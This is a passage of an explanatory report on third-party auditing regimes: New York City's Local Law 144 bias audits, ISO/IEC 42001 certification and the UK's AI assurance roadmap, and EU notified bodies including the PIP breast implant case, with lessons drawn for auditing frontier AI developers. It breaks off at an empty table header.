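Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves whether to let in outside evaluators, but New York City has made outside audits compulsory for certain hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use such software to have an independent auditor measure it for racial and gender bias every year, and to publish the result. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues call it the first law to create a third-party audit regime for AI in *Auditing Work* (2024). The city specifies what auditors must measure but has no scheme for approving or supervising them.

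### Which hiring tools need an audit

Local Law 144 applies to machine-learning software that replaces or "substantially" assists human decisions about hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and published its detailed rules in *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). An employer needs an audit if it relies on the software's score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

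Suppose a bank chooses whom to interview by giving the software's score 40% of the weight, and a questionnaire and a recruiter's opinion 30% each. The bank needs an audit because the score counts more than either of the other factors. An insurer that leases the same software but weights all three equally doesn't need one, although its applicants get the same scores. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Groves and colleagues found that software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Their interviewees said late changes to the wording had taken many companies out of scope.

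Most employers lease the software from a vendor, but the duties fall on employers and employment agencies, partly because the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate among all groups. A ratio of 1.0 means that the group's rate equals the highest rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The published table must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

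Here is a made-up year of applications to one employer:

| Period | Men the tool passed | Women the tool passed | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 100 of 200 (50%) | 48 of 150 (32%) | 0.64 |
| July to December | 100 of 200 (50%) | 66 of 150 (44%) | 0.88 |
| Whole year | 200 of 400 (50%) | 114 of 300 (38%) | 0.76 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and is a reason to investigate. The tool in the example has a ratio of 0.76 over the whole year, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool. This is hardly an audit by the ISO/IEC definition, because the tool has no requirement to meet. For the same reason, an auditor can't wrongly pass the tool, and the equivalent error is reporting a wrong or misleading ratio.

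An auditor can produce a misleading ratio with correct arithmetic. The rules let auditors leave out particular periods as long as the choice is public, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study. An auditor who analysed only July to December would correctly report a ratio of 0.88. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city's guidance contains almost nothing about sampling, and that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick data that gave excellent results.

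### Who counts as an independent auditor

The law defines an independent auditor as a third-party expert with no financial stake in the tool's success or the employer's finances. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a stake, since the employer hires the auditor. New York City has no pool of accredited auditors and no register like the one California has legislated for, so anyone who meets the definition can do the work.

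Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and experts between July 2023 and January 2024 and found little agreement on what an auditor is. Some firms calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on fixing problems, or certified that someone else had done the audit properly, and several firms combined these services. Two interviewees refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor must never give advice. Another said that working closely with clients on their data improved the audit. For some early audits, employers used a different department of their own, on the theory that it was independent enough.

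Many interviewees had audited companies with which they already had a relationship, and two said that broader consulting on responsible AI paid better than the audit. Those consulting fees give an auditor a further reason to be lenient. Nobody routinely reviews the audits, so a lenient auditor is probably unlikely to be caught, and it would risk only its reputation because auditors need no licence. Groves and colleagues report no auditor admitting to changing a ratio for a client, but people rarely admit such things to researchers, and not every firm with published audits agreed to an interview.

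The market seems concentrated even though entry is easy. *Local Law 144 Statistics*, from the anonymous website AI Audits USA, cites an unnamed 2025 academic study in which Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced about 20% of the published reports and BABL AI about 16%.

### Getting the data

Getting the data was often the hardest part of an audit, and calculating an impact ratio is easy once the auditor has it. The employer must commission the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and has no legal duty to hand them over. Some vendors worried about trade secrets or sensitive data, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers sometimes blocked access. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said his firm had to be aggressive to get what it needed.

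Some employers had never recorded applicants' ethnicity or gender and concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. The rules forbid auditors from guessing these characteristics, but interviewees said it still happened, often based on names. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the national population is. If someone assigns gender at random, both groups will have roughly the same selection rate and the impact ratio will be close to 1.0, however biased the tool is.

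### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) measured how many of 391 employers had published an audit. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for the documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list consisting mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. They checked what the students found, then emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed any documents.

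| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but the other 380 had not necessarily broken the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way that puts it out of scope. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have sent its notice to applicants by email, which the law allows. It might also have posted its audit somewhere the students didn't look. Less innocent explanations are that it had never heard of the law or was hiding a bad result. An outside observer can't tell these cases apart, and so can count only the employers that comply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

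Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. That may be a success for the law, though nobody knows whether the human recruiters who took over are less biased.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. However, Wright and colleagues report that auditors in the companion interviews said many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that line. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. One employer had removed its audit from its website before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

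Selective publication could produce this pattern even if every auditor were competent and honest. If 100 employers commission accurate audits, 50 get a bad result and 49 of those hide it, the public sees 51 reports, only one of them unfavourable. Employers have good reason to hide bad results, because a discrimination lawsuit that uses the audit as evidence could cost far more than the maximum fine for a single violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

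The rules let auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because ratios from very small samples are unreliable. Under this rule, auditors left 20% of all ratios out of the published tables, mostly those for indigenous groups.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), a policy paper based on the same interviews, says the law "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of third-party auditing, but credits it with giving auditors a standard test and prompting some companies to adopt broader safeguards.

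### The Comptroller checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

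AI Audits USA reports that DCWP examined 32 companies and found one compliance problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. If all 17 were real breaches, the city had caught about 6% of them. Some may not be breaches, since the Comptroller's staff also had to judge whether the law covered each tool, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The Comptroller's staff were checking the regulator's work, so their findings don't show whether the private auditors' ratios were right.

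DCWP had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The agency had relied on complaints to find breaches. But applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain, and in 2024 Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In January 2026 DLA Piper warned employers that enforcement might become stricter, and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, forecasts more investigations and real penalties. All three firms sell services that employers are more likely to buy if they expect stricter enforcement, so these forecasts are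 weak evidence that it has begun.

### What approving the auditors would have changed

Narrow scope, employers' discretion and weak enforcement explain the shortage of published audits much better than the lack of approved auditors does. Even if the city had accredited every auditor before the law took effect, and all of them had calculated every ratio correctly, the 23 employers that considered themselves out of scope would have had no reason to hire one. Employers with bad results could still have hidden them, and DCWP would have struggled to find those employers.

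Wright and colleagues propose remedies for these problems. The law could cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. It could also require employers to file their audits in a central, public repository. If auditors had to file them too, employers could no longer withhold bad results. The city would need to know who the auditors are to enforce that duty, so a register would help even if it did nothing to ensure their competence.

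Supervision would have helped more with audit quality. A supervisor could have banned in-house audits, set rules for sampling and distinguished auditing from consulting. It could also have recalculated some of the published ratios from the original data. If the figures on market share are right, inspecting three firms would have covered more than half of the published reports. Groves and colleagues recommend standards of practice for auditors and suggest a supervisor modelled on the one for US financial auditors.

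Researchers saw the need for oversight of auditors before the law took effect. Groves and colleagues cite *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of algorithmic auditing by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, among the works that called for clear standards, compulsory disclosure of audit reports and a more formal profession, including accreditation. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) pointed to older audit markets in which clients had compromised their auditors by selecting and paying them.

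Accreditation would have helped less with access to data. A vendor might trust an accredited auditor more, but could still refuse to cooperate unless the law required it to.

No one knows how much harm the unapproved auditors did. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether any of the published ratios were wrong, because they had only the reports and not the underlying data. The interviews show that some bad practice occurred, but not how often.

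### Hiring software and frontier models

New York's auditors had an unusually simple task. The city gave them a formula, so two competent auditors with the same complete data should get the same answer. An auditor assessing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to decide which tests to run and how much a reassuring result proves. New York's experience doesn't show whether unapproved auditors would do much worse at that than at calculating ratios, or whether a few expert organisations would do it well without any approval.

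Null compliance should also be less of a problem at the company level, because a regulator can list a dozen frontier developers, whereas nobody knows how many of New York's thousands of employers use covered tools. But the problem could recur within each company if the law lets developers decide which models need an audit. If Northgate could exempt a model by classing it as an internal research tool, an outsider who found no audit of that model could not tell whether Northgate had broken the law, just as the Cornell students could not tell whether employers had.

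Mistakes in hiring audits are also easier to find afterwards than false passes on catastrophic risks, because a second auditor can recalculate the ratio a year later if the employer has kept its records. Frontier auditing has one advantage on access. Northgate usually holds the evidence Harrow needs, so a law could penalise Northgate directly for withholding it, whereas a New York employer may be unable to get the data from its own vendor.

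## Certificates for AI management systems and the British plan for AI assurance

Companies can have the way they manage AI certified by an approved body, which is itself checked by another body. This system is more elaborate than New York City's, which let anyone who met a short definition audit hiring software. The certificate shows that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, procedures and records an organisation uses to govern its AI. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, a page from the UK's national accreditation service, lists leadership, risk management, operational controls and continual improvement among the areas the standard covers.

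### From the company to its certifier

Suppose Northgate wants such a certificate, and Harrow has set up as a certification body. Northgate first assesses the risks of its AI and chooses controls to deal with them. It records these in a statement of applicability, which also defines what the certificate will cover.

Harrow then audits Northgate under two sets of rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which came out in 2025, adds requirements for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board, NABCB, gives to certifiers, lists both clause by clause. Harrow must audit Northgate in two stages before granting a certificate. It returns for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and for a recertification audit in the third year before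 the certificate expires.

Northgate chooses Harrow and pays its fees, which is the client-pays model. The standards allow this model but try to limit the conflicts of interest it creates. Harrow must show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. It may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Staff who have consulted for Northgate must normally wait two years before auditing it. These rules reduce *V*, the value of Northgate's future business, because Northgate can't offer Harrow consulting work in addition to certification. They don't change *p*, because Northgate can still move to another certifier if Harrow fails it.

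The rules on access are stronger than anything New York's auditors had. Before the audit, Harrow must ask whether Northgate will withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data. If Harrow decides it can't audit the system properly without that information, it must postpone the audit until Northgate provides access. However, Harrow makes this decision itself, and postponing the audit delays its fee.

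### From the certifier to the accreditor

An accreditation body checks Harrow. At NABCB, this starts with a document review. Harrow lists where its procedures address each clause of the two standards, and the assessors mark whether they agree.

A certifier may not follow its own procedures, however good they are, so accreditors also watch audits. By September 2025, UKAS was piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and witnessing certifiers' work in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, Harrow must require its clients to accommodate such observers.

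A certifier can also choose its accreditor. BSI, the British certifier, already had Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 when UKAS accredited it in November 2025, according to BSI (2025). In March 2026 BSI added a third accreditation, from the American body ANAB (BSI, 2026). BSI evidently wanted recognition in more markets, which is harmless. But a certifier that found UKAS too strict could apply to a less strict accreditor instead, and few of its clients would know that the standard was lower.

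Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and peer evaluation is meant to hold them to it. Peers know the work and can recognise a poor assessment, but they have a reason to be lenient because their colleagues will evaluate them in turn. Outsiders who rely on a certificate from another country have to trust peer evaluation with almost no way to check it.

### Auditors' qualifications and time

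ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have a university degree or equivalent education, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems. Within the past five years, they must have audited management systems under a more experienced colleague, either for ten days or in three audits.

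Team leaders need experience of every stage of at least three management-system audits, and should have gained it under someone who had carried out at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. The standard lets three information-security audits count instead for up to two years after the year it came out, presumably because such people were rare in 2025. An audit in 2027 could therefore have a leader whose previous audits all concerned information security.

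These requirements are much less demanding than Chiodo's idea of an audit team that mirrors the development team role for role. An experienced information-security auditor could meet them with a year of AI work and three days of training, so certifiers should be able to find enough people. The requirements also suit the job, which is mostly checking procedures.

They suit an assessment of dangerous capabilities much less well. A biologist who could see that Northgate's written quiz was the wrong test would not qualify as an auditor unless she had also spent four years in information technology or data protection. Harrow could bring her in as a technical expert, but she would work under the direction of an auditor who might have only one year's experience with AI. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the team as a whole to have the skills that the client's activities call for, but Harrow writes the detailed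 criteria. A team without a biologist would therefore be a problem only if Harrow had thought to require one or an accreditor noticed the omission.

The standard also controls how long an audit takes. Certifiers that compete on price have a reason to shorten audits. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore has an annex on calculating audit time and another with worked examples, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). Harrow can divide the total time among its auditors but cannot reduce it, and it must add time where needed to follow up each failure it finds. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier also considers the client's size, complexity, sites, outsourced work and previous results, and records its reasons. If accreditors enforce this, Northgate can't get a shorter audit by switching to another accredited certifier, although it might still get a more lenient audit.

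### Why a certified developer can release a dangerous model

Every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Northgate may not put Harrow's mark on a model or imply that Harrow has certified one.

The restriction makes sense because Harrow checks whether Northgate's management system is effective, whether Northgate has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for, and whether it has met the system's objectives. This is mostly a compliance review, so if Northgate judged biological misuse unlikely and chose its written quiz as the control, it could pass by showing that staff ran the quiz as planned.

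Harrow has some room to object, because it must also ensure that the risk assessment adequately reflects Northgate's activities. An expert team could use that rule to challenge the quiz. This adds a little adequacy review, though how much depends on who is on the team.

The three-year cycle is also slow for a company that releases models often. If Northgate releases a new model every four months, nine will come out while the certificate is valid, and Harrow will visit three times. Northgate has to tell Harrow promptly about major changes to its management system, but it can release a much more capable model without changing its procedures.

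A certificate for an AI management system is evidence that a company is careful. A company that keeps records, assigns responsibility and investigates incidents is less likely to forget a test or release the wrong version of a model. But a buyer would learn very little from the certificate about what a particular model can do, even if the certifier never issued a false pass.

### Watching an audit and repeating it

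Accreditation does not by itself show whether certified companies do what the standard requires. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents accreditation as a possible mark of credibility for firms that check AI, but does not estimate how often accredited certifiers wrongly issue certificates.

A witnessed audit can show an accreditor's assessor whether auditors are able to do good work, but not whether they do it when unobserved. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier and client to agree to an observer's presence beforehand, so the auditors know which audit the accreditor will watch.

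Repeat audits of certified companies picked at random would be more informative, but the accreditor would need many of them to estimate the share of certificates that are false. If one in ten of Harrow's certificates were false and a repeat audit always caught a faulty company, three repeat audits would have a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of finding nothing wrong. Thirty would have a 4% chance. That many audits would be expensive, but ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that uses AI, so there could eventually be enough certificates to sample from.

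### How certificates without accreditation reach buyers

A company can sell certificates without accreditation, meaning that no accreditation body has checked it. A buyer may not notice, because the certificate can cite the same standard and use the same wording as an accredited one, and carry a professional-looking mark.

Some unaccredited work is hard to avoid when a standard is new. UKAS wants to see a certifier audit real clients before accrediting it, so the certifier has to find clients first. ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in 2023, and UKAS accredited its first certifier for it almost two years later. In the meantime, a British company could buy either a certificate backed by a foreign accreditor or an unaccredited one.

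Certificates for individuals had the same problem. In September 2025 the UK government found that existing qualifications in AI assurance were of uncertain quality and that none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. On 18 August 2026 UKAS accredited PECB to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems. PECB (2026) claims to be the first body to receive this accreditation from UKAS.

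Buyers can use UKAS's CertCheck service to find accredited certifiers, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to confirm a certificate's status to anyone who asks. This protects careful buyers, but a purchasing department that only needs a PDF for its files may never check.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of helping its customers obtain certificates and audit reports they had not earned. The accusations concern information security rather than AI management. They mainly involve certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, and SOC 2 reports, which are audit reports on how a company protects its customers' data.

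*Delve* (2026), by deepdelver, alleges that the company Delve fabricated evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that then approved them without real checks. According to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*, the allegations also include identical audit reports and the use of unaccredited overseas certifiers. Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Several customers, including the software company Lovable, say they are moving to its rivals.

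Delve's explanation could account for a lot of shared text. Reports on the same standard describe the same requirements, and auditors have no reason to rewrite those descriptions for each client. Templates would not explain identical test results or conclusions written before any testing. An investigator would need to compare the client-specific parts of the reports and check the dates on the drafts.

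If the allegations are true, the audit firms should have noticed first, since they signed the conclusions. But they may have had little reason to object. Suppose a platform sends an auditor 200 clients a year, each paying $5,000. The auditor could lose $5,000 a year by failing one client, but $1 million a year by annoying the platform. An intermediary like this can create strong pressure to be lenient even when no single client matters much. ISO/IEC 17021-1 partly addresses the problem by barring certifiers from offering their services as linked with those of a management-system consultancy, although a software platform might argue that it isn't a consultancy.

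The accreditor would be the next layer of oversight for the ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. An assessor comparing ten of a certifier's reports could spot copied findings that no individual customer would see. But if the certifiers had no accreditation, as the anonymous author alleges, no accreditor had any reason to read their reports. SOC 2 reports fall outside the ISO chain, so whoever supervises the audit firms would have the equivalent duty.

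*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves face liability and regulatory scrutiny, even if they did nothing wrong.

### Three ways to improve AI assurance in Britain

In a September 2025 roadmap, the British government considered which kind of approval to develop first for firms that check AI. The roadmap covers "AI assurance", which is broader than auditing and includes any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. It compares three kinds of approval and leaves out certification of AI products.

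| Option | What someone approves | Main benefit the government expects | Main reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual | Firms can show that their staff have the right skills | Depends on training and qualifications, and the limits of the profession are unclear |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Customers get more consistent work from different firms | Slow and costly, while methods are often bespoke and still changing |
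| Accreditation | A firm | Credibility and access to foreign markets | Few suitable standards, and firms offer very different services |

The government chose to begin with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. Its best argument is that experts do not yet agree on how to assure AI systems, so certifying one process could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and then discourage firms from improving that process. The government also pointed to the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost put many firms off.

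The same argument counts against certifying people, though less strongly. Nobody can test whether an auditor is competent without some agreement on what competent work is. The government partly accepts this, since it considered an official regulator for the profession premature and asked for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework first. But skills such as interviewing staff or sampling records change more slowly than methods for testing models, so a qualification in them should stay useful for longer.

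The government still saw a possible role for accreditation. It thought that having accredited certifiers certify assurance firms' own management systems might be the most feasible way to improve those firms in the near term. Certification would show that a firm is well organised but not that its judgements about AI are correct, for the same reason that Northgate's certificate doesn't guarantee the quality of its models.

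The roadmap names four barriers to a good market: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. It omits the fact that clients choose and pay the firms that assess them. A qualified auditor whose employer depends on Northgate's fees faces the same pressure as an unqualified one. Registration could help a little by giving her something of her own to lose, but only if employers or the law require it. Otherwise, an auditor whom the profession expels can keep working.

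### A market that needs more people

The UK government estimated that more than 524 companies worked in British AI assurance in 2024, employing about 12,500 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (roughly the value of an industry's output minus what it buys from others). Independent firms make up a fairly small part of this total because it includes companies that do other kinds of assurance.

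The government thinks the figure could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes the barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. At 2024 output per worker, about £81,000, it would require some 230,000 people, or eighteen times the 2024 workforce. Software will probably do more of the work by then, and the forecast may be too high. But if demand grows anywhere near that fast, employers will be under heavy pressure to hire people who don't yet have the skills.

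Firms already struggle to find auditors. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the roadmap found that auditors need knowledge of AI risks, law and ethics, and the sector they work in. Technical auditors also need a deep understanding of complex systems. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. The government concluded that newcomers have no clear route into the job.

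Poor tools make the shortage worse. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Poorly trained auditors are likely to trust whatever number the software produces, even when a well-trained auditor might recognise that the metric is bad.

### What Britain had delivered by late 2026

Accreditation moved fastest, although the government had expected it to matter later. In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to completing UKAS's ISO/IEC 42001 pilot and another 12 were applying. BSI passed in November and ISOQAR by March, according to Manufacturing Chemist (2026). LRQA has also announced its accreditation. UKAS has since ended the pilot and handles applications as part of its normal operations. If all 19 succeed, Northgate will have plenty of accredited certifiers to choose from, which should keep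 prices down but also make it easy to replace a strict certifier.

The professional side of the plan took longer, and the government did not announce the consortium that would develop it until June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. The consortium's first-year tasks, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, include a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registration, and a list of the information that assessors need from clients. These should be ready by about mid-2027. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, says AI auditing is likely to be the starting point for professional certification.

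Some of the consortium's members have potential conflicts of interest. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the consortium. It has campaigned for registration of AI assurance professionals and would be an obvious candidate to run a register. BSI is a member alongside UKAS, which decides whether BSI keeps its accreditation. These organisations know the subject, and the consortium would be weaker without them. But they also gain from a scheme that attracts many members, and may be less enthusiastic about one that expels people. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which criticised New York's audit law, is also a member and has less to gain from a large scheme.

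The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to assess highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January the government signed a £10.5 million contract (before tax) with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to run a Centre for AI Measurement from April 2026 to March 2030. NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, it takes about 95% of the money and leaves little for grants to assurance firms. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, an invitation to an event on 10 November, still described funding for other organisations as a future opportunity.

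There is a good case for spending the money this way, because better measurement methods could help every auditor, whereas a grant to one firm pays only for that firm's tool. The lack of agreed methods was also the government's main reason for postponing process certification. The centre's programme includes work on how to define what a test measures and how uncertain the result is. If it succeeds, Harrow and a rival could test the same model and get comparable results, which would make back-checks much more useful.

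The contract doesn't require any such result. *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists performance indicators that count activities: at least three research outputs a year, three collaborative projects or industry events, and similar numbers of other events and training sessions. The centre could meet all of them without making any audit more accurate. DSIT also awarded the contract without competition because, it said, there was for technical reasons no reasonable alternative supplier.

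## European notified bodies from breast implants to the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, but a manufacturer can't legally sell breast implants in the European Union without a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are certifiers that EU member states designate to assess products under EU law. They have assessed medical devices since the 1990s, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, now extends their role to some AI products.

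### One country's approval and the whole EU market

Suppose Harrow wants to become a notified body under the AI Act. It applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established, which may have the national accreditation body assess it. If Harrow passes, the authority designates it, notifies the European Commission and the other member states, and monitors it afterwards. According to *Notification*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, only bodies that have completed this procedure may act as notified bodies.

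Northgate can then hire Harrow or any other body designated for its kind of product, in any member state, and pays for the assessment. A certificate from any of these bodies lets it sell throughout the EU, so a manufacturer that expects a German certifier to be strict can use one elsewhere and still sell in Germany. This makes *p*, the chance that a strict certifier loses its client, higher than it would be in a national market.

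Member states have a reason to be lenient as well. If a country with 2% of the EU's population approves Harrow, and Harrow wrongly passes a product that sells evenly across the EU, about 98% of the harm falls on people in other countries. The country that approved Harrow keeps all the jobs and tax revenue Harrow brings. A stricter authority would lose business to its neighbour without protecting its own citizens, who could still buy whatever the neighbour's certifiers had passed.

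The AI Act has some defences against this, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. The Commission and other member states can object to a new notified body within two weeks if the body is accredited, or two months if it relies on other evidence. The Commission can also investigate a body whose competence is in doubt, and suspend or withdraw its designation if the member state won't act.

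Notified bodies must tell one another which certificates they have refused or withdrawn, so a company would struggle to take a failed product quietly to another certifier. It could still withdraw its application when the assessment started to go badly, and the notified body would then have no refusal to report.

It is unclear how often manufacturers look for lenient certifiers, or how often states look the other way.

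### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. PIP put the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, on its implants from April 2001 to March 2010, according to a ruling by France's highest civil court (Cour de cassation, *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B*, 2023). An appeal court had found that PIP began using an unauthorised gel at the end of 2002.

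French authorities established in 2010 that the gel in PIP breast implants was industrial silicone, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). The fraud had therefore lasted about seven years under TÜV Rheinland's certificates. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

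TÜV Rheinland maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. It also called the fraud undetectable. The criminal courts sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison and recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. Being a victim does not rule out that TÜV Rheinland was careless in missing the fraud.

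TÜV Rheinland could have found evidence of the fraud by comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implant sales. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), PIP had bought far too little of the approved Nusil gel for the number of implants it sold. For example, a manufacturer that sells 100,000 implants, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes. If its invoices show purchases of only 10 tonnes, at least two-thirds of the gel came from somewhere else. The French appeal court concluded that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed such inconsistencies at an audit on 24 to 26 November 2004, more than five years before the scandal broke.

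An auditor of a frontier developer could make the same calculation with computing power. If Northgate's chips ran for far more hours than its declared training runs and customer use could explain, Harrow would have reason to ask about undisclosed models. The calculation works only if the auditor sees both sets of records and the client hasn't falsified them.

### What the courts required of a certifier

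PIP became insolvent, so women with its implants sued TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received hers in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. Her case reached the EU's Court of Justice as C-219/15.

In February 2017 the European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. However, once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices. But it left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages from notified bodies, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*.

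This rule gives a certifier a reason not to look very hard, because it has to investigate further only when it has evidence of a problem, and it will find less evidence if it examines less. The Cour de cassation's 2018 ruling did little to remove that incentive. According to Jones Day, the court held that TÜV Rheinland should have investigated further because its French subcontractor had said that it checked PIP's records of raw materials. A certifier that had never checked those records might therefore have been less likely to be held liable.

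According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, two French rulings in 2024 went further by finding that a certifier could be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections that the circumstances called for, which could have revealed the defect. This weakens a certifier's defence that it did not know about the defect.

French courts disagreed for years over the claims for compensation. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court overturned that ruling in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay what they had received, and the Cour de cassation reopened the case in 2018. German courts had rejected every such claim they had heard before Schmitt's case went to the Court of Justice, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

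A later order from Toulon awarded €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case involving 20,000 women, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. If all of them qualified, the total would be €60 million. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned all or part of three appeal courts' judgments and sent the dispute to a fourth appeal court, in Lyon, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*.

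Delay and uncertainty reduce *L*, the loss a certifier expects if someone discovers a false pass. Suppose a certifier thinks a scandal would bring a 30% chance of having to pay €60 million fifteen years later. At an interest rate of 5%, that expected payment is equivalent to about €8.7 million today. Damage to its reputation comes sooner and may well worry the certifier more.

### Stricter designation and longer waits

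In 2017 the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which repealed the directive that had governed PIP's implants. Certifiers needed a new designation to work under the MDR, and these came slowly. By 2020, 18 bodies had one, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) from Team-NB, the notified bodies' own association. In 2025, 52 had one, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026).

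The table combines Team-NB's year-end counts with figures that notified bodies reported for the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission ordered. Applications and certificates are running totals as of each October.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
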